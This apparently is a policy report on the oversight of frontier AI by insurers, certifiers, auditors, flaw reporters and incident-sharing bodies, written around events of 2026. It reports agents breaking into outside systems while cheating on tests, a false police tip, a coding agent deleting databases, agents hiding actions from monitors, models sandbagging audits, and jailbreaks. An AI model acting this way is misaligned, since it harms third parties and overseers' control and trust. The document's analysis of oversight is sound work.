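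### Example, accident or politics

The record since 2023 suggests that a deadline agreed with governments did more than Anthropic's example to get many of its rivals to publish safety frameworks. OpenAI and Google DeepMind copied the idea from Anthropic within months, but most other developers waited. At a summit in Seoul, companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks before the AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, published theirs around the time of the Paris summit, as Wildeford recorded at the time. Anthropic's example may still have shaped the content of these later frameworks, since Wildeford describes the Seoul promises as growing out of company policies like Anthropic's.

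Cause and effect are harder to establish in 2026 because the events came so close together. The three companies were already discussing a standards body before Anthropic's essay appeared, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, so the essay did not start that work. Public alarm over the Hugging Face attack did not prompt Hassabis's proposal, because Hugging Face disclosed the attack two days after he made it, but the alarm may well have made the other companies more willing to listen.

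The strongest evidence that AI developers follow one another's example is that Altman matched Amodei's pledge on embedded evaluators within a day. But Amodei had cited the Hugging Face attack, which had hurt OpenAI, so Altman had reasons to promise outside scrutiny regardless of what Anthropic did. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The accord also led Meta to agree to an outside auditor, although Zuckerberg had argued that the industry did not need to coordinate.

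Better evidence could separate these influences. If Anthropic's example is what moves OpenAI, OpenAI should go on to match the more demanding terms, such as METR's right to publish without approval, even after political pressure from Washington fades. Companies responding mainly to that pressure will do only what the accord requires. It would also be informative if a developer outside both the accord and the Paris call adopted terms like Anthropic's before having an accident of its own. The FTC's investigation may provide more direct evidence, because it is expected to compel testimony from executives and documents from companies that could show what they discussed before making their pledges.

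If Anthropic's example was found to have mattered, that would count in developers' favour, since only a company with a frontier model can be the first to let inspectors examine one. Developers would still share the credit with outsiders such as METR, which sells no frontier model and published its own proposed terms the day before Anthropic announced their arrangement. METR wanted private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access.

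## Insurers, auditors and flaw finders in frontier AI

The kinds of outsiders who set norms for wiring, cars and software are all now at work in AI. Insurers sell cover for AI mistakes, laboratories certify AI products, and researchers report flaws in models. So far they have much less influence over the developers whose models could cause a catastrophe than over businesses that use AI, because no insurer sells enough cover for such a loss and no tester can buy a model before its release.

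### What insurers will cover

Until recently, most business insurance policies did not mention AI. A cyber policy might pay for a data breach that involved an AI tool, and a general liability policy might pay if a chatbot defamed someone. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls this unstated protection "silent AI" cover and reports that insurers are withdrawing it.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for most American commercial insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and advertising claims arising from generative AI, according to National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave*. The form for products liability, Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), removes cover for bodily injury and property damage. Ordinary policies still cover many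 AI losses, as the law firm Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) points out.

Three large insurers, AIG, W. R. Berkley and Great American, have asked state regulators to let them exclude AI claims from corporate liability policies. Berkley's wording would bar any claim tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it did not plan to use its exclusion immediately. One claim that worries insurers comes from a Minnesota solar company, which wants more than $110 million from Google because an AI search summary invented a state lawsuit against it.

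Cyber insurers have moved the other way, and the leading ones now state that they cover security failures caused by AI, though the limits can be low. In an example from Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), a company with $5 million of cyber insurance has only $500,000 for an AI claim. These policies are also designed for break-ins. In April a coding agent deleted the production databases of a company called PocketOS, using a valid access key that gave it too many permissions. A cyber policy might not have covered the loss, because nobody had broken in.

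Specialists are filling part of the gap. Armilla sells policies through the Lloyd's of London market that cover false output and models whose performance drifts, according to *Armilla AI* by Lloyd's. FF News' *Armilla AI Raises Lloyd’s-Backed Coverage to $25M* (2026) reports that it now offers up to $25 million in coverage per organization. The reinsurer Munich Re covers AI model errors up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

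An exclusion does little for safety by itself, because an insurer that will not pay for a loss has no reason to prevent it. Chicago's fire insurers backed William Merrill's laboratory because they had to pay for fires. Specialist insurers that cover AI are therefore the most likely to do the same, and they often test a system by simulation before they insure it.

### Certificates for AI agents and products

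The closest modern counterpart to Merrill's laboratory is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents (programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little supervision). AIUC has ties to Anthropic, so it is not a complete outsider. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, used to work there, and one of Anthropic's founders, Ben Mann, invested in its first funding round, according to Fortune (2025).

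AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, covers six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and harm to society. *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026) describes the process, which usually takes four to eight weeks. Sigman works for Schellman, the first firm AIUC accredited to audit against the standard.

1. The company chooses which agents to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps in its policies, documents and safeguards.
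2. AIUC helps the company to close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent with realistic tests. Some try to slip it hidden instructions or make it leak data, and others check whether it invents facts or uses its tools unsafely.
4. An audit firm examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard.

AIUC repeats its technical tests every quarter. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices, was the first company to obtain insurance through the AIUC-1 certificate, after testing with more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. Such testing is much more demanding than the questionnaires cyber insurers often rely on.

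AIUC's weakness is that it has so many roles. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by the security executive Lenny Zeltser, points out that the company writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance. The customer picks its own auditor and decides which agent to submit. UL, by contrast, would not help manufacturers fix products that had failed its tests.

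AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. That is a real incentive that most certifiers lack, but it is weaker if other insurers bear most of the losses. AIUC says outside insurers back its policies, which cover up to $50 million, according to Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million*. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements on safety and harm to society, the areas closest to catastrophic risk.

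UL's own work on AI has so far consisted of reviewing paperwork. Its testing company, UL Solutions, published UL 3115, an outline of requirements for AI-based products, on 31 October 2025. The outline covers areas such as robustness, data handling, transparency and human oversight. According to UL Solutions' *AI Safety Certification and Stewardship Services*, it applies to a particular product and its intended use. Other standards, such as ISO 42001, cover how a whole organization manages AI.

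In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, talks about testing how a system responds under different conditions, but says the service is currently only document review. A certificate applies to one version and one use at one point in time. For now, UL 3115 is closer to the audits of the chemical industry's code than to Merrill's test of asbestos paper. It may become stricter, since UL can revise an outline faster than a full standard.

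A business could obtain either certificate for a customer service agent without anyone examining how the developer of the underlying model trained it or guards its weights. The certificates may well make ordinary AI products more reliable, but they put little pressure on a frontier developer.

### Why small losses are easier to price

Insurers can price a loss that strikes many customers independently. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10,000 businesses use AI agents and each has a 1 per cent chance a year of a $100,000 mistake. The insurer expects 100 claims and $10 million in losses, and in about 19 years out of 20 it will receive 80 to 120 claims. If it charges each business $1,300, it collects $13 million and can nearly always pay the claims. After one year it can also estimate the risk to within about a fifth, so it can see which precautions reduce claims and offer discounts for them.

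Now suppose that all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a 1 per cent chance each year that it fails all of them at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a bad one, so it needs $1 billion in reserve.

It also learns very little from experience. The chance of ten years without a failure is 90 per cent if the true annual risk is 1 per cent, and 99 per cent if it is 0.1 per cent. Ten years without a failure would therefore barely help distinguish the two risks, although the fair premium is $1,000 per business at the higher risk and $100 at the lower. By then developers would also have replaced the model many times.

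Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims at once from a failure in a widely used model, AI Central reports. Some policies therefore exclude events in which one AI failure hits many customers. This means insurers are most willing to cover losses confined to one company, which are the lowest priority in frontier safety frameworks.

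### A developer that could not pay

Like a small reactor start-up, a frontier developer could owe far more than it owns, which weakens its incentive to take care and to buy insurance. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage (again, the figures are invented). The public's expected loss is $1 billion a year, but the developer's is $50 million because it cannot lose more than it has.

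A precaution that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would save the public $500 million but the developer only $25 million, so a developer that considers only its own losses would skip it. The developer also wouldn't choose to insure the whole trillion dollars, because that would cost at least $1 billion a year and nearly all of the money would protect victims whom it could never have paid.

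A law could change this by requiring the developer to carry $500 billion of cover. The fair premium would then be $500 million, and the precaution would cut it by $250 million, which is more than the precaution costs. With the $50 million of cover that insurers sell today, the precaution would cut the premium by only $25,000.

In practice, the biggest developers may go without insurance because insurers don't offer enough cover, rather than because they can't afford it. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told Hindustan Times that they are willing and able to buy billions of dollars of cover, but that cover on this scale "just doesn't exist on planet Earth". He sells AI insurance, so he has an interest in demand for it. Still, developers have good reason to insure against losses that they would survive and have to pay, such as Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement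 in 2025, as S&P Global noted. The example applies to losses that would bankrupt them.

Some people in the industry want the US government to cover the largest liabilities. That could persuade insurers to cover losses below some limit. Taxpayers would bear the losses above it, and developers' incentive to prevent those losses would be as weak as before unless the government charged for the risk.

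### Trout's mutual and the lesson of cyber insurance

Trout, who works at AIUC, proposes that governments require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes. He wants the law to encourage one specialized insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual like the nuclear operators' NEIL. It would cover risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a company it owns, since it would still bear the risk.

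Trout argues that even well-meaning developers may take too little care, partly because they compete for market share and because rivals benefit from safety research that one company pays for. A mutual insurer, owned by the developers it covers, would make each developer bear part of the others' losses, so each would have a reason to want strict inspections of them all. Trout expects no such insurer to appear unless the law requires it.

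In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff expect much less from insurance, based on insurers' experience with cyberattacks. An AI insurer would have even less data on catastrophes than cyber insurers had on attacks, and a developer that expected lawsuits would have the same reason as a hacked company to avoid writing down its findings.

This experience counts most heavily against leaving AI safety to the ordinary insurance market, and Trout does not trust that market with catastrophic risk either. He considers a broad mandate with shallow cover the worse option. The disagreement is about whether a purpose-built insurer could do better. A mutual could require access to a developer's records as a condition of cover, which a cyber insurer with competitors could not easily do. But it would have no history of losses to draw on, so its premiums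 would depend on experts' judgement of each company's precautions.

The nuclear mutual does not have to make that judgement alone, because INPO inspects the plants and the NRC can shut them down. An AI mutual would need inspectors of similar quality before its premiums were a useful measure of risk. Developers would own the mutual and so have a say in its requirements, but the inspectors would not have to come from a company that trains frontier models.

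### What an auditor has to see

IIHS can buy a finished car, but an AI auditor may need to examine an unreleased model, a version without safeguards, or the company's internal records. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late 2025 most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary customer. A few had early or deeper access, under contracts whose terms were rarely public.

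Testing a model without its safeguards shows what it could do if they failed. A filter may block every question about making a pathogen, but someone who stole the weights could run the model without the filter. Internal records show which models the company has. Without them, an auditor could correctly find the public chatbot safe but miss a more capable research model that staff use with fewer restrictions.

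Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how far they can trust an audit. The costs are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment |
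| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models and training data; internal messages about safety; authority to examine any system or decision | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
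| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; checks on the hardware; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no sign that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack, but this finding depends heavily on what the company chose to disclose. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, looks for models that deliberately do badly on them, and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes the other may cheat.

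The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage among the first AAL-1 audits. In January it projected that AAL-2 would be possible by mid-2026, and that the higher levels might be ready in 2027 if developers and governments soon invested in the technology. METR's later arrangement inside Anthropic provides some of the access AAL-2 requires, but not access to the models' architecture.

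A shortage of qualified auditors and developers' worries about leaks are probably bigger obstacles to audits than price. A $1 million audit would cost a company that spends $1 billion a year on research 0.1 per cent of that budget. A secure computing environment can partly address the worry about leaks by letting the auditor run tests without seeing the model's weights or showing the developer the questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

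Hiding the questions matters because developers could otherwise design to the test, as carmakers did when they strengthened only the driver's side. A developer can also give a model new tools, loosen a filter or replace the model overnight after the test, whereas a car keeps the structure that IIHS crash-tested. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest inspecting a company's management once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring the public service continuously. A finding would lapse when the facts behind it changed.

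More than 40 people wrote the paper, including staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, UL Solutions and AIUC, all of which could gain work if developers took its advice. The levels are still worth taking seriously, and are most useful for stating what a cheap audit cannot find.

### Who requires the audit and who pays for it

A developer that invites auditors can also limit what they see, so a legal duty matters more for frontier AI than it did for cars. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits of frontier developers from 2028. In California, a 2025 bill, AB 1405, would have made AI auditors enrol with a state agency that could receive complaints about them. Another bill that year, SB 813, would in its original form have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and a certificate would have given the developer a defence against some injury lawsuits.

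That defence would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification without forcing them to. But it could have weakened the threat of liability, which gives insurers their reason to inspect. If a lenient certifier could protect a developer from lawsuits, the certificate would create the same moral hazard as membership of the chemical industry's code.

At least one developer, Anthropic, has asked for legally required testing by qualified third parties. The harder question is whether an auditor can stay independent of a developer that pays it. Financial auditors face the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop enormous frauds, as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients.

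This problem is worse in frontier AI because there are so few developers. UL's inspectors visited thousands of factories, so UL could afford to lose a manufacturer it had angered. An auditor that earned all its income in equal shares from four frontier developers would lose a quarter of it if one left, and possibly its access to the most interesting models. Evaluators who charge nothing still depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

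Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before taking jobs at companies they have audited. They also want auditors to be inspected by a body modelled on the one that oversees American accountants. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor. A government could, for instance, charge all frontier developers a levy and assign the auditors itself. The developers would still bear the cost, as nuclear utilities do through INPO's dues, but none could dismiss an auditor for a harsh report.

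### Reporting flaws in models

Anyone with an account can look for flaws in a released model, but the developer can close the account. Developers' terms of use commonly forbid customers from bypassing a model's safeguards, which safety testers try to do. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked developers to promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith safety research. The Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research helps only partly, because it may not protect someone who tests a chatbot for discrimination or dangerous advice rather than for security flaws.

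*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it affects. Brundage and colleagues also want legal protection for testers who follow good practice.

Developers have adopted parts of this, mainly through bounties. Anthropic began offering rewards in 2024 for universal jailbreaks, methods that get past a model's safeguards on many subjects. In 2025 OpenAI offered $25,000 for one that defeated its safeguards on biology. It required participants to sign a confidentiality agreement, so it controlled publication, as many software makers do with their bounties.

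The deadlines that worked on software makers fit AI less well, because a developer often cannot remove a flaw completely. A programmer can correct a faulty line of code, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of weights, so its developer has to retrain it or add a filter, and either may only make the bad behaviour rarer. Suppose a trick gets dangerous instructions out of a model once in 50 attempts, and a new filter cuts this to once in 5,000. An attacker whose program makes 10,000 attempts can still expect to succeed twice. A researcher who has promised to publish after the flaw is fixed then has to decide whether the filter counts as a fix.

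The same trick may also work on other companies' models, since developers train them in similar ways. If a researcher tells only one developer and publishes once that company has responded, the report exposes users of the other affected models. The need to warn every affected developer at the start is a strong argument for the shared system that Longpre and colleagues proposed. That system could not fix copies of a model whose weights are public, because anyone who holds a copy can leave out the new filter.

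Sometimes the flaw lies partly outside the model. At PocketOS, the agent broke its safety rules, but the access key also let it delete far more than it should have been able to. Other businesses would not have learned from a report sent only to the model's developer that they should check what their own agents could delete.

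## Incident sharing and joint safety teams for frontier AI

Airlines learn from one another's accidents through CAST, aviation's joint government and industry team. A similar team for frontier AI would need an agreed definition of an incident, a common record, protection for those who report, members with the authority to make commitments for their companies, and an investigator independent of the company involved. By late 2026 only the definition was close to ready. The dates of that year's agent incidents are largely public, which makes the incidents a useful test of how much the other four requirements matter.

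### Who disclosed what, and when

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company said it had contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement, but did not know which model the agent used (Hugging Face, *Security incident disclosure*, 2026).

The agents belonged to OpenAI and had been taking a test of hacking ability under reduced safeguards when they searched other companies' systems for the answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led the company to investigate, and it connected its agents to the attack the next day. It announced its responsibility on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that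 they were already cancelled.

On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report. METR and Redwood Research, another independent research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

The July news prompted Anthropic to review its own tests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the review found three cases in which Anthropic's models had got into real systems. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed the cases on 30 July, and they dated back to April. Google and Meta made disclosures later. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a security company's co-founder, counts roughly 30 accounts of incidents from the four developers between July and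 October. About half of the incidents reached an outside party, and some of those parties waited a long time to be told.

| Incident | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face on 11 July | OpenAI made the connection after 9 days and announced it a day later |
| An OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal | OpenAI told the Australian government after 84 days |
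| An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false tip on 18 July | Anthropic noticed after 72 days and told the police in early October |
| Google's Gemini was involved in a breach in May | Google confirmed it after about four months |
| OpenAI found on 25 May that a model had put a file online in order to cite it | OpenAI published the case on 16 September, after 114 days |

These delays had different causes. Anthropic told the Philadelphia police soon after it found the tip, but took more than two months to find it. OpenAI already knew about the uploaded file. It had planned to collect several such cases before publishing them, but now says it will publish sooner, even before it has fully fixed a problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. OpenAI also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but did not disclose it and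 later said it was not a security incident. It admitted some other episodes only after third parties reported them, according to The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026). Sam Altman has said that the company must first make sense of enormous activity logs and work with the affected organizations.

### Whether the warnings came in time

The most useful early warning did not reach the right people inside OpenAI. In late May, about six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and getting internet access it should not have had. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several such signs. By then,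 Anthropic's models had also got into outside systems, but Anthropic had not noticed. An agreement to share incidents could hardly have helped when neither company had recognized its own.

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents nine days after OpenAI did. Matias and Zhang (2026) say in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that developers soon identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed before.

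Publicity did less to prevent new failures. One of Anthropic's July findings was that test machines had a live internet connection while the models believed they were in an offline simulation. In August another Anthropic model, meant to fill in a practice government form, submitted 19 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's real website. It had already submitted one in May. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the practice form had failed to load. Checking what each test could reach would have been relevant to both failures, although the visa test may have needed some internet access.

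The problem recurred in October at a smaller company, Trajectory Labs, which tests AI agents. It gave some agents an impossible task, and they tried to get into the website of Epoch AI, a research organization. Trajectory redirected them to a local copy, but they returned to the real site twice. *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026) describes how both organizations voluntarily published accounts the following month. Epoch proposed that testers get consent from anyone they might affect, monitor tests while they run, and report fully afterwards. The incident came three months after the Hugging Face attack, so news of that attack had evidently not made precautions routine across the field.

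### An agreed definition and a common record

CAST could begin with crashes, which are easy to recognize, but agent failures are harder to define. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examined nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, found no consensus on what counted as an AI incident as of July 2025.

On 16 October 2026, three US agencies defined a "control incident" in voluntary guidance for companies that train or test advanced agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the term covers cases where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. A near miss is an event that stopped short of this but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The visa applications seem to qualify as a control incident, although the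 State Department said its systems were never compromised.

The definition excludes cases in which an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving. This helps researchers study what models do unprompted, but the co-founder writing in TechRadar considers it a blind spot for potential victims. If an agent deletes a company's files, the loss is the same whether or not an outsider tricked it, so a joint team would probably have to track both kinds of incident.

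It would also need a threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of cases of problematic behaviour, many from tests designed to provoke it. Suppose, hypothetically, that a developer has 20,000 such cases and a team that can study 100 a day. The team would need 200 working days, by which time the developer might have replaced the model. If the team studied only cases that reached an outside system or came close, and one in 500 did, it could spend half a day on each of those 40 cases and finish within a month.

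Nobody has a complete record of incidents to apply such a threshold to. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) catalogues agent incidents by how far the agent knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it tried to hide this. TechRadar's contributor thinks the true number of incidents since July is probably over 80, while developers have given about 30 accounts. Participants at a federal workshop in May asked for common reporting formats and consistent terms, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

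### What the law makes developers report

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or injury. State officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold for a mandatory report, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research institute GovAI. New York's RAISE Act, which requires a report within 72 hours, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News. Matias and Zhang, responding to New York's rules, want independent reporting to cover openly available models and agents as well.

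OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities of the attack, the most serious incident of the year. But EU law does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

The US government began to press for more in October. Its new Super Intelligence Force, a White House group that coordinates AI policy, called reporting a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that the announcement did not specify how the government would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored it. Jay Clayton, who leads the group, has said it is considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The group's recommendations are due around the start of February 2027.

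GovAI proposes that reporting laws cover near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer. Such tracing could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an agent had attacked it but did not know whom to contact.

### What developers tell one another

The main private channel is the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information about flaws (such as ways around a model's safeguards), threats (such as attempts to steal a model), and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* reports that all six member companies took part in the pilot and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements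 at member companies but does not describe them, so outsiders cannot judge how large they were.

The Forum's agreement was 16 months old when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers could not share incidents they had not recognized, so the agreement is not much to blame for that gap. But it does less than CAST, whose members commit to particular measures. The agreement governs what a company may do with shared information and does not oblige it to change a test or delay a model. The executives who signed the White House accord could commit their companies, but only to each company's own controls.

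The Forum and GovAI disagree about near misses. The Forum thinks voluntary sharing generally suits near misses better, because companies will say less if telling a rival can trigger a duty to tell the government, and because broad rules would bury serious reports under trivial ones. The excess of trivial reports is a real problem, as the tens of thousands of cases suggest, but a severity threshold could deal with much of it. The concern that companies will say less is harder to answer. Still, OpenAI's decision not to disclose the wiki episode is a reason to doubt that companies will volunteer enough when they judge the severity themselves.

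Incidents can also cross borders. On 25 September, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, Reuters reported. Hatz discusses research by Ding (2024) on American cooperation over nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing complex safety technology took a high degree of trust, since each side risked exposing sensitive information. Telling the other side that an agent has escaped and is not a deliberate attack would expose much less than fully explaining the cause, so the two countries may be able to use the channel for warnings before they can use it to learn from each other's incidents.

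### Who investigates

The METR and Redwood analysis is the closest AI has come to an independent accident investigation, but OpenAI set its limits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises. They stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the relevant period as 7 to 13 July. That left out the warning signs in May and the agents' further activity inside OpenAI's own network up to 19 July.

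The NTSB investigates airline crashes without waiting for the airline's invitation. GovAI wants the law to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious AI incidents and near misses. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has proposed letting investigators run the models involved, read complete records of the models' actions, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Investigators might also retrain a model without some of its data to see whether the behaviour disappears.

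The ability to rerun an incident would give AI investigators an advantage over the NTSB, which cannot repeatedly fly the same crew into the same storm. It works only if the developer has preserved the model and the environment it ran in, because a model can behave differently even under similar conditions. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research prototype after the attack and restricted access to it. That was a sensible precaution, but nobody outside the company can now repeat the experiment unless OpenAI agrees or a law requires access.

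### Confidential reports and the public's right to know

A confidential reporting system can hide failures from the people they affect. The argument for confidentiality in aviation is that pilots report more mistakes when nobody can use the reports to punish them, and the extra reports help prevent accidents. Hoefer points out that a candid AI incident report would be just as valuable to someone suing the developer, since it would record what engineers knew and when. GovAI suggests trying safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early, honest reports.

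The comparison with pilots is imperfect because the party seeking protection is often a company rather than a frightened employee. In a hypothetical case, a developer would face $50 million in claims if an incident became known, and outsiders have a 20 per cent chance of finding out. Silence has an expected cost of $10 million, compared with $50 million for reporting, so the developer stays silent. A safe harbour that cut the claims to $5 million would make reporting cheaper than silence, but the victims would lose $45 million. A $250 million fine for concealment would raise the expected cost of silence to $60 million and leave the victims' claims intact.

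A company could avoid the fine by not looking for incidents, since it would then have nothing to conceal. A law could reduce this problem by requiring developers to monitor their agents and keep the logs. It could also protect engineers who report incidents. California already protects some employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, but the Forum's agreement and the new federal guidance are about what companies share.

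Sharing the basic facts but keeping engineers' explanations confidential removes much of the conflict. The NTSB wanted prompt notice of the basic facts when aircraft nearly collided. Australia's government could likewise have learned of an agent's entry into the Medicare portal within days of OpenAI discovering it, even if the engineers' analysis took months and stayed private.

### Learning when the worst accident may be the last

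Aviation became safer partly by studying crashes, which were terrible for the people aboard but left the industry able to learn. The worst accident that frontier developers worry about might leave nobody able to learn from it. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

Frontier AI had many incidents in 2026 that people easily survived, and aviation also began studying near misses as crashes became rare. Several of the 2026 failures had ordinary causes, such as tests that could reach real websites and alerts that came late. A joint safety team could reduce such failures, which would also remove some of the ways a larger disaster could happen.

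A shared incident record contains only the incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model makes 100 serious attempts to evade its controls and monitors catch 80. Its successor also makes 100 but hides them better, so monitors catch only 20. Recorded incidents fall by three-quarters, while undetected attempts rise from 20 to 80. Suppressed collision alarms gave similar false reassurance near Reagan National Airport. Unlike airliners, some AI agents have already tried to hide what they did. A joint team would therefore have to keep testing its monitors with planted failures, and could not treat a year with few recorded incidents as evidence that the next model was safe to release.
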